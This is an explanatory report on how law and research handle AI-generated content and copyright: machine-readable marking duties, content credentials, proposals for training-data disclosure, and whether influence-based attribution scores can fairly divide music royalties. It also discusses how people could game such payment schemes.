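Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect that AI generated or altered them. The duty has applied since August 2, 2026 to systems that came onto the market on or after that date. Older systems had until December 2, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* says that files already in circulation before August 2 don't need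 marks.

The marks must be effective, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. The Act's recitals mention watermarks, metadata and cryptographic signatures among the possible techniques. In June, the Commission presented a voluntary code with practical steps for complying (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). People who use these systems to make deepfakes have a separate duty to disclose that the content is artificial, though in an evidently artistic work they can do so in a way that doesn't spoil it.

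A company can comply by putting the same mark on everything its system makes. Unlike ProMark's codes, this mark doesn't vary with the training data. A streaming service can use an Article 50 mark to identify a generated song as synthetic, but the mark gives no information about the songs the model was trained on.

A second California law, SB 942, requires slightly more. Providers with more than a million monthly users must offer a free detection tool and embed a hidden disclosure in generated images, video and audio. The disclosure gives the provider's name, the system version and the time of creation, so forensic tools don't have to infer which generator was used. An amendment moved the law's start date to August 2, 2026.

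### Content credentials

Content credentials are signed records attached to a file under a voluntary standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A program that creates or edits a file writes a manifest, a list of statements about what it did. It also computes a hash, a short code that changes if the content changes, and signs the whole record with a private cryptographic key. Other software can then check who signed the record and whether the file has changed since.

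Suppose a user gives an image generator a photograph of a harbour, asks for the same scene at night and crops the result in an editing program. The generator's manifest can list the photograph as an input and label the picture as the output of a trained model. The editing program adds a second manifest, which records the crop and refers to the first. Anyone who inspects the file can see that the photograph was an input, but not which training pictures the model learned from to depict a harbour at night.

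Content credentials can therefore carry an input record from one program to the next. A developer could also use them to list training works, but it would first have to know which ones to list. The signature proves who made the statements but doesn't prove that they are true. Credentials are also easy to lose because screenshots don't preserve them and some websites strip metadata from uploads, so their absence doesn't prove anything about a file's origin.

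None of these rules requires a developer to identify the training works that shaped a particular output, whether by influence scores or any other method, and no other law in force in the EU, the UK or the US is known to require it.

### Proposals that go further

The European Parliament's resolution *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026) calls for an itemised list of every copyrighted work that a developer used for training, and similar records for works that a system consults while answering users. The EU's intellectual property office could then notify the owners. If a developer didn't comply, courts would presume that it had used the relevant works unless it proved otherwise. The resolution passed on March 10, 2026, by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions, but it isn't binding.

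A developer could make such a list without any attribution method, by logging each file as it enters the training set. Finding the owners would be harder, because copyright arises without registration and so there is no complete register to compare the files with. The European Commission has been studying a register in which owners could record that they refuse AI training, with digital fingerprints to recognise copies of their works. The fingerprints could not identify a picture whose owner never registered it.

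Trade secrets are the main point of disagreement. According to the resolution, merely naming other people's content doesn't reveal a trade secret. The Commission says its template balances openness and confidentiality, and has promised only to explore further mechanisms. In the US, the TRAIN Act, a bill introduced in the Senate in 2025, would not require developers to publish their training records. Instead, a copyright owner who believed in good faith that a developer had trained on her work could obtain a subpoena for the records. If the developer refused to comply, this would create a presumption that it had copied the work.

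These proposals would help the illustrator prove that a company used her drawings. But presuming that the drawings were in the training set would not help a court determine whether they had shaped the picture in question.

One proposal in the EU debate would require that answer. *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* reports that authors' societies have proposed payment when a work has been used and has influenced an output, but that the factors that establish influence are still unspecified. If any influence is enough, nearly every training work might qualify for nearly every output, but if the output must have depended on the work, attribution decay suggests that very few works would qualify. A threshold in between would require a reliable measure of each work's contribution, which influence scores don't yet provide.

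GESAC, which represents 32 European authors' societies, avoids this difficulty in its own submission to the Commission. GESAC (2026) argues that AI output "necessarily uses and embodies protected works, even where individual works are not identifiable". It wants generative services, and the broadcasters and platforms that use their outputs, to pay for those outputs without anyone having to name the works behind each one. Dai and Gifford's results support part of this argument, because an output can depend on the training set as a whole without depending on any one artist. But "embodies" is stronger than the evidence supports, since a model can learn from protected works and produce something that contains none of their protected expression.

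Governments are also looking at payments that don't require attribution. According to *EU AI Tax Targets Publisher-Competing AI Output* (Mills, 2026), a German paper of November 27 would tie payment to AI output that competes directly with human work, but it doesn't define "direct competition". *Trinásť krajín EÚ navrhuje, aby firmy vyvíjajúce AI platili umelcov* (Teraz.sk, 2026) reports that thirteen EU countries asked the Commission on December 3 to consider a statutory right to payment for creators whose works are used to develop AI. The advocacy group Open Future proposes a collective payment tied to training in *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026).

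Such schemes may not satisfy people who want credit. Wührl and colleagues point out that a blanket licence can meet some financial interests, but a writer can build a reputation as an expert only if readers know which contributions are hers.

The table compares the rules with the main proposals.

| Rule, standard or proposal | What it concerns | Method that could meet it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53(1)(d) | Dataset | Records of datasets and crawling |
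| California AB 2013 | Dataset | Records of datasets and licences |
| AI Act, Article 50(2) | Origin of the file | Watermark or signed metadata |
| California SB 942 | Origin of the file, including the system that made it | Watermark or metadata, with a detector |
| C2PA (voluntary) | Origin and editing of the file | Signed metadata, which can include an input record |
| Parliament's itemised list (proposed) | Dataset, work by work | Log of training files, with fingerprints to help find owners |
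| Payment for influence on an output (proposed) | Sources of one output | Input record for supplied works; no reliable method for training works |

### Tracing a harmful output

People other than copyright owners might also want to know where an output came from. If a chatbot wrongly states that a surgeon has lost her licence, she will want the statement corrected whatever its source, but the engineers correcting it need to know why the system made it. If the chatbot looked up a web page, its log should show which one. If a training document contains the same claim in the same words, an exact-match search can find it.

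But the model may have combined the surgeon's name with another doctor's case, so that no document contains the false claim. An influence function would still return a ranked list, perhaps headed by articles about other people with her surname. Chang and colleagues found influential passages of this kind. An investigator who treated the top result as the source would wrongly blame its author for the false claim.

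Tracing a problem to a dataset is more realistic. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, one of the collections used to train Stable Diffusion, contained links to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. They could check because the list of links was public. The finding justified removing the links, although it didn't show which generated pictures those images had influenced. A developer who suspects that a whole dataset causes harmful behaviour can also train a smaller model without it and compare the two.

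### What an outside auditor can check

An auditor can estimate how training data influenced the outputs of the OLMo language models because their parameters and training data are both public. Developers of many other open models release only the parameters, and most commercial services release neither. Wührl and colleagues identify this lack of disclosure, along with technical problems, as an obstacle to attribution.

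The AI Office can obtain more information than the public can. The AI Act lets it demand documents from a developer and, if those aren't enough, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Office has these powers to supervise compliance with the Act and investigate serious risks, so an illustrator can't count on it to use them to find the sources of a picture.

Without the data or the parameters, an auditor can still check some things:

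- **Marks.** She can test whether a file carries a valid signature or watermark, if the provider offers a detector.
- **Crawling.** A website owner can compare the crawler names in a public summary with the site's own visitor logs. A match shows that the crawler came, but not that the developer kept the pages for training.
- **Memorisation.** She can prompt the model for a particular work and look for a long, distinctive copy, though a failed attempt settles little.

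She can't confirm that a training summary is complete or run a leave-one-out test. If the company says a work had no influence on an output, she has to take its word for it.

A company could protect most of its trade secrets by giving an independent laboratory supervised access, in which the laboratory runs tests on the company's machines and publishes only the results. The company could also publish a hash of the training set when it releases the model, so that the laboratory could later confirm that nobody had swapped the files. The hash wouldn't prove that the company had trained the model on those files and no others. To test that, the laboratory would need saved copies of the model from different points in training, and would have to repeat some of the training steps between them.

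## Can artists be paid according to attribution scores?

*Computational Copyright* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) argues that developers should pay musicians royalties instead of a single fee for training on their work. With a single fee, a developer pays the same whether the generator later earns a million dollars or a billion. Streaming royalties rise with a service's income, which gives musicians a reason to keep supplying new work, and royalties from generators could do the same. A flat fee also ignores differences between works, because a recording that shaped thousands of popular outputs earns no more than one that shaped none. Paying by influence would fix both problems if someone could measure the influence well enough.

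### Generative Content ID

Deng and colleagues base their scheme on YouTube's Content ID, which finds copyrighted music in uploaded videos and sends the videos' income to the music's owners. Content ID can measure how long a recording plays in a video, but a generated song usually contains no such clip. Their version, Generative Content ID, instead gives each training piece an influence score for each generated song and multiplies that score by how much people play or license the song. It then pays the training pieces' owners from the service's pooled income.

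They tested the scores on two models that generate notes instead of sound. One learned from 5,000 excerpts of mostly classical piano music and the other from 28,000 excerpts of pop melodies and chords. As in the LDS tests on images, they checked the scores against models retrained without random groups of excerpts. The rank correlation was 0.30 for TRAK and 0.35 for LoGra on piano music, and 0.37 and 0.41 on pop. Three measures of musical similarity had almost no predictive value on pop, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.07.

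The few most influential excerpts also resembled the output. But other excerpts, which Deng and colleagues call "hidden influencers", had high influence scores and little resemblance to it. Removing these lowered the probability of a generated sample more than removing random excerpts did. A scheme that paid by resemblance would pay the owners of these excerpts little or nothing.

Even with attribution scores, a payment scheme needs a rule for dividing the money. Suppose a generated song earns $110 and the scheme pays the three highest-ranked pieces. An equal split gives each about $37, while weighting them by rank at 1, 1/2 and 1/3 gives them $60, $30 and $20. Deng and colleagues simulated payments for 500 generated songs under several such rules. The table shows the share of the total that went to the best-paid 1% of training excerpts.

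| Excerpts paid per song | Equal split | In proportion to score | Weighted by rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.6% | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| 10 | 13.0% | 14.7% | 22.7% |
| 100 | 4.3% | 5.1% | 13.7% |
| 500 | 2.6% | 3.2% | 10.8% |

The researchers describe the rule as a knob a platform can turn to make incomes more or less equal. A platform that paid all 28,000 excerpts equally wouldn't need attribution. The figures compare excerpts, not people, so they don't show how unequal musicians' incomes would be.

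### Dividing payments by Shapley value

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, divide the money with the Shapley value, counting all of an owner's works as one unit. They value each combination S of owners by how probable the output is under a model trained on their works:

v(S) = log p_S(output)

An owner's share is their Shapley value divided by the sum of everyone's, with negative values set to zero. If three owners have values of 3, 1 and −1, they get 75%, 25% and nothing.

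In a test on art, the researchers trained a model on all of WikiArt except the works of Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt, then fine-tuned it on different combinations of those four painters' works. The painter whose style a picture was in generally received the largest share of the credit, and when a prompt mixed styles, the credit was divided among the painters named. Similar tests on company logos and text also gave plausible results. For a medical abstract, the most valuable of five text collections was one of medical abstracts, while a collection of European Parliament proceedings had a negative value.

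Because the method retrains the model for each combination of owners, it doesn't rely on influence functions and can account for duplicates. But the number of combinations doubles with each additional owner, from 16 for four owners to about 4.2 million for 22. Wang and colleagues expect the scheme to work best with a handful of owners. They suggest approximating the values for larger groups and calculating shares for only a small sample of transactions.

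When a picture had no direct connection to any of the four painters, the shares were nearly equal. The researchers consider this a good result because no painter gets a disproportionate amount. But the shares always add up to 100%, so the painters would split the full royalty for a picture that none of them had shaped. The scheme could avoid this by first measuring how much more probable the picture became when the model learned from all four, and reducing the payment if the increase was negligible.

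### How much of the payment should depend on the score?

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) accept in *What's a Credit Worth?* that attribution scores are noisy, and ask how much of an artist's income should depend on them. Their unit is the catalogue, all the works that one artist or label licenses together. This suits payment because one owner receives the money for those works, and because removing a whole catalogue changes a model more than removing one song.

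Each owner gets a fixed fee f and a royalty at rate ρ:

payment = f + ρ × (score × revenue)

The right rate depends on the score's informativeness, which is

I = Cov(â, a*) / Var(â)

where â is the measured score and a* is the catalogue's true contribution. This is the slope of the line that best predicts the true contribution from the score. If a score that is one point higher goes with a true contribution that is 0.1 higher on average, informativeness is 0.1. When the errors are purely random, it lies between 0 and 1. It is 0.5 if the errors vary as much as the true contributions do.

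To find a benchmark rate, Zhang and colleagues balance two aims. They want payments to rise and fall with true contributions, but they also want to spare artists large random swings in income. Writing v for score × revenue and c for true contribution × revenue, they maximise

ρ · Cov(v, c) − (α/2) · ρ² · Var(v)

where α is the artist's risk aversion, or how strongly she prefers steady payments. Setting the derivative to zero gives ρ = Cov(v, c) / (α · Var(v)). Under the paper's assumptions about revenue, this simplifies to

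ρ = I / α

with anything below 0 raised to 0 and anything above 1 cut to 1.

For an artist with a risk aversion of 1.5, an informativeness of 0.9 gives a royalty rate of 0.6, while 0.1 gives about 0.07. If the revenue credited to her catalogue rises by $1,000 in a month, her payment rises by $600 at the higher rate and about $67 at the lower. The fixed fee covers the rest of what she needs to accept the deal.

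Better attribution would make royalties fairer, but a company that cared only about profit would never choose the benchmark rate, even if attribution were perfect. In the basic model, a royalty makes the artist's income less predictable, so the company has to offer her a higher fixed fee and gets nothing in return. Its cheapest contract is therefore always a fixed fee alone. The benchmark applies only if the company, an auditor or a legislator also wants pay to follow contribution.

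Competition between companies may not help much either. If artists license exclusively and choose the company with the most accurate attribution, a company in second place gains nothing from improving until it overtakes the leader. If a company offers every artist the same contract, it first loses those with distinctive styles, who tend to have better alternatives and are the hardest to replace.

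### Tests on 22 and 100 catalogues

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Audio Open, a diffusion model for sound, on 475 tracks by 22 artists. They then trained 22 more versions, each without one artist's tracks. For each of 200 generated clips, they measured how much worse each version fitted the clip than the full model did, and treated the difference as the missing artist's true contribution. The table compares these contributions with the scores from two attribution methods.

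| Result | EK-FAC | D-TRAK |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation between artists' scores and contributions | 0.050 | 0.054 |
| Average linear correlation | 0.188 | 0.177 |
| Artists whose scores moved the wrong way | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Typical size of a score relative to the true contribution | 7,966 | 5.25 |

For the artists in the third row, scores tended to be higher for clips to which they had contributed less, so a royalty based on those scores would tend to pay them more for those clips. Some of these results may be due to chance, because the margin of error for most artists' correlations included zero.

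In the last row, EK-FAC's scores are about 1,500 times as large as D-TRAK's. Multiplying every score by the same number wouldn't change the artists' shares of a fixed pool, but it would multiply their pay by that number if a contract paid a set amount per point. Dividing every score by one number also can't correct scores whose scale differs from artist to artist or whose sign is wrong.

Part of the error may come from how true contribution was measured. Removing a catalogue made the fit worse in 97.6% of the 4,400 comparisons, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that the measure works. But the full model generated the clips, and retraining alone can make the fit worse, as the MS-COCO deletion tests showed. Training a second model on all 22 catalogues would show how much of the change comes from retraining.

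At a risk aversion of 2, no artist's scores were accurate enough for a royalty to beat a fixed fee. The only scores accurate enough at any other setting were D-TRAK's for a classical artist with 31 tracks, and only when risk aversion was 1 or less. EK-FAC's scores for what appears to be the same artist had the wrong sign.

The second test used a model of melodies and chords, trained on music by 100 artists, with 500 outputs per model. LoGra clearly did better than TRAK, but no artist qualified for a royalty under either method. The rank correlations were in the same low range as for audio. Deng and colleagues found a higher correlation, 0.41, for LoGra on the same kind of model and music, but on a different task. They predicted the effect of removing random groups of excerpts, whereas the newer study ranked artists by their contributions to one output, which is closer to what a royalty statement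 would require.

For the median artist in the audio test, true contributions varied only about 5% as much as the errors. At a risk aversion of 2, this gives a royalty rate of about 0.02, or two cents per credited dollar, so nearly all the pay would come from the fixed fee. By Zhang and colleagues' measure, current methods achieve about 10% of the benefit of perfect attribution. Scores would need to be 25 to 40 times as precise to reach 50%.

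These were small models fine-tuned on small collections. A commercial generator is trained on far more catalogues, and if attribution decay holds for music, each catalogue will have less influence and be harder to score. A major label's whole catalogue might still have a measurable effect, so labels could qualify for royalties before most of their artists do.

### What the music industry is doing

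STIM, the Swedish society that collects royalties for more than 100,000 songwriters, composers and publishers, launched a licence for AI music in 2025. According to CISAC's *STIM launches world's first collective AI music licence*, licensees must use an independent attribution service, preferably the startup Sureel, that can trace each output to the works that influenced it. The first licensee was the Stockholm startup Songfox. STIM deliberately limited the licence's repertoire.

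In its advice to members, STIM is more cautious, calling attribution "a relatively new and untested method". It divides the money for training equally among all the works in the licence. It intends to divide the money for outputs according to each work's influence on them, but if attribution isn't reliable enough, it will divide that money according to how the service used the works in training. For now, licensees send in monthly attribution analyses so that STIM can evaluate the technology. *Sweden's STIM built an ecosystem for training AI models on copyrighted music* reports that developers have to build Sureel's system into training. The licence therefore doesn't help with models that Suno and Udio trained without it.

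On June 10, 2026, Warner Music Group announced an agreement to buy Sureel. Warner says that Sureel's technology breaks each work into components and traces how AI models use them, and that Sureel will keep serving the rest of the industry as a standalone platform. Warner also licenses its music to Suno and Udio, as Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group acquires Sureel AI, the attribution startup* reports. In September, Warner's chief executive told staff that its artists and songwriters would share in revenue from Suno's more than two million paying subscribers, according to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters set to* (2026).

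The purchase would give a company that receives AI royalties control of a service that helps divide those royalties. STIM's licence calls for neutral attribution, and songwriters signed to other companies would have good reason to ask for an outside audit even if Sureel remained fair.

The Canadian society SOCAN began working with another attribution company, Musical AI, in July 2026. SOCAN (2026) names the company an approved technology partner and says that creators should have to opt in before AI companies use their music. Musical AI scores recordings and compositions separately, which matters because the two often have different owners. Hypebot's *SOCAN and Musical AI to Track (and Eventually Pay) Creators* (2026) points out that the agreement doesn't set up a royalty system yet.

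SOCAN Magazine's *SOCAN is exploring new technology to protect music creators* says the project will explore whether attribution is accurate and reliable enough to base payments on. The first pilot uses publicly available AI-generated songs. It can show what Musical AI's reports look like, but it can test whether they are right only if the sources of some songs are known.

Sony Group has developed two methods for tracing AI-generated songs to their sources. If the developer cooperates and gives access to the model, the program uses unlearning, as some of the image methods do. Otherwise, it compares the song with existing music. According to Science Japan (2026), Sony says the technology will let songwriters and publishers demand compensation for unauthorised use.

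Complete Music Update's *Sony boffins say new tech can reveal what music went into the* (2026) explains that the research behind Sony's technology produces a score for each track. It adds that turning these scores into percentages for artists would take much more work, although press reports said the technology could find a song to be 30% Beatles and 10% Queen. The methods with and without model access also gave very different results for which tracks were influential.

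Most public accuracy figures come from research. Sony's method identified a known training track perfectly, according to Music Business Worldwide. That is easier than dividing credit for a new song among many tracks. The results from Deng's and Zhang's teams are more relevant to royalties. The announcements from STIM, Warner and SOCAN give no accuracy figures for Sureel or Musical AI. Until the two companies' methods are tested against retrained models, a songwriter can't know whether the scores they produce are better than those that failed in Zhang's study.

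### How people could manipulate the scores

If payments depend on attribution scores, people will try to raise their scores. Wang and colleagues assume that owners are honest, but acknowledge that some might pad their collections with pictures they don't own or with AI-generated ones. Music is just as easy to generate in bulk. Zhang and colleagues cite a report from the streaming service Deezer that 44% of its newly uploaded tracks were AI-generated.

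The most profitable way to pad a catalogue depends on the payment rule. Under STIM's equal payment per work for training, someone who registered 1,000 short tracks would earn more than someone who spent a year on ten songs, unless STIM screens what it admits. Payment by influence would favour tracks that score highly for almost every output, such as those Han's team found in two music generators. Someone who learned what these tracks have in common could make more of them.

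Someone might also profit by copying another person's work, since a near-duplicate takes part of the original's Shapley share. The near-duplicate can reduce the original's leave-one-out score to zero, so a rival could also use copying as sabotage. Grouping all versions of a composition into one unit would prevent both, but only if the system recognised the copy.

Researchers have also published attacks in which a contributor alters works before submission to raise their attribution scores. Influence functions are an obvious target because they give higher scores to examples that affect parameters few other examples constrain. An altered recording might therefore score well without improving the generator's music.

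If artists could report their own scores, they might gain by misreporting them, even without raising the average. Suppose an artist's scores for two months are 2 and 10, and she reports 5 and 7. If the service earns the same in both months, her total royalty stays the same but her income is steadier. Zhang and colleagues prove that this smoothing helps any risk-averse artist who receives a royalty, and that adjusting the royalty rate can't prevent it. They recommend that the platform calculate the scores, with oversight by an auditor, collecting society or regulator.

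The platform also has a financial interest in the scores. EK-FAC and D-TRAK gave some artists scores with opposite signs, so a company could try several methods and keep the one that minimized its payments or sent the most money to catalogues it owned. It could choose the number of works paid per song in the same way. A contract could prevent much of this by fixing the method, settings and payment rule in advance, and by letting an independent laboratory recalculate a random sample of scores.

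A company might also avoid per-song royalties by using its generated music to train another model or by selling it as training data. The original artists would have contributed to that model or dataset, but they would not be paid for it if royalties covered only the songs that listeners hear.

### Paying without measuring influence

| Method | What sets the total | What sets each owner's part |
|---|---|---|
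| Fixed fee | Negotiation | The owner's own contract |
| Pooled payment | A share of the service's income | A rule, such as equal shares or streaming figures |
| Levy | A charge set by law | The rules of the fund that collects it |
| Influence royalty | The service's income | Attribution scores |

Fixed fees are simple and protect artists from noisy scores, but they don't rise as the service grows unless the parties renegotiate. A licence that expires every year or two would partly solve this, though a famous label can bargain for a higher fee much more easily than an unknown songwriter.

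With a pooled payment, artists benefit from a service's growth without anyone having to trace a song. GEMA's *Two components* proposes one in which a generator would pay 30% of its net income, or $3 million on a net income of $10 million. In case the service earns little, it would owe a minimum royalty based on how much music it produces. Businesses that later use the generated music, for example as background music, would also pay, at least as much as they would for human music. GEMA charges for generating music in Germany, wherever the developer trained the model.

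A levy works similarly, except that the law sets the charge and a developer can't avoid it by refusing to negotiate. Many European countries have long put levies on blank discs or copying devices to compensate authors for private copying. An AI levy could pay musicians whose work a company used without a licence but who can't prove it. Depending on the law, though, they might lose the right to refuse the use of their work.

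Both methods still need a rule for dividing the money. Equal payment per work encourages people to register as many works as possible. Payment by streaming figures is harder to manipulate with unheard tracks, but gives most of the money to stars, including those whose music the generator hardly used. An input record can be used to divide money for works that users supply, but not for the music that trained the model.

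Supporters of influence royalties can argue that attribution shouldn't have to meet a higher standard than the music business's existing measures of use, which have never been perfect. Streaming services such as Spotify divide a common pool by each owner's share of streams, regardless of what individual subscribers listen to. Bars and shops usually pay for a blanket licence, and societies divide much of that money using samples or data from radio and other services. Content ID has wrongly flagged videos for years and is still the industry standard.

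Attribution scores shouldn't have to be exact to be used for royalties. A royalty statement covers months of outputs, so random errors in individual scores will partly cancel out. Expensive attribution methods would also become affordable if a service applied them only to a sample of outputs. Complete Music Update puts the cost of attributing one track with Sony's method at about $250. If a service attributed one in every 10,000 generated songs, the average cost would be 2.5 cents per generated song.

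However, sampling reduces only random error. When a collecting society samples radio broadcasts, it counts plays that actually happened, and a larger sample gives a better estimate. If an influence method systematically gives an artist the wrong sign, scoring more songs won't correct the error. Artists can also check a radio playlist, whereas checking an influence score requires the model and its training data.

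A collecting society could test attribution before anyone's income depended on it. For a year, it could pay artists by a simple rule while also calculating what each would have earned from influence scores. During that year, a laboratory could retrain a licensed model without some of the catalogues, and repeat the full training several times to measure the noise. If the scores predicted the effects of removing those catalogues better than the simple rule did, the society could begin to distribute a small part of the money according to the scores.
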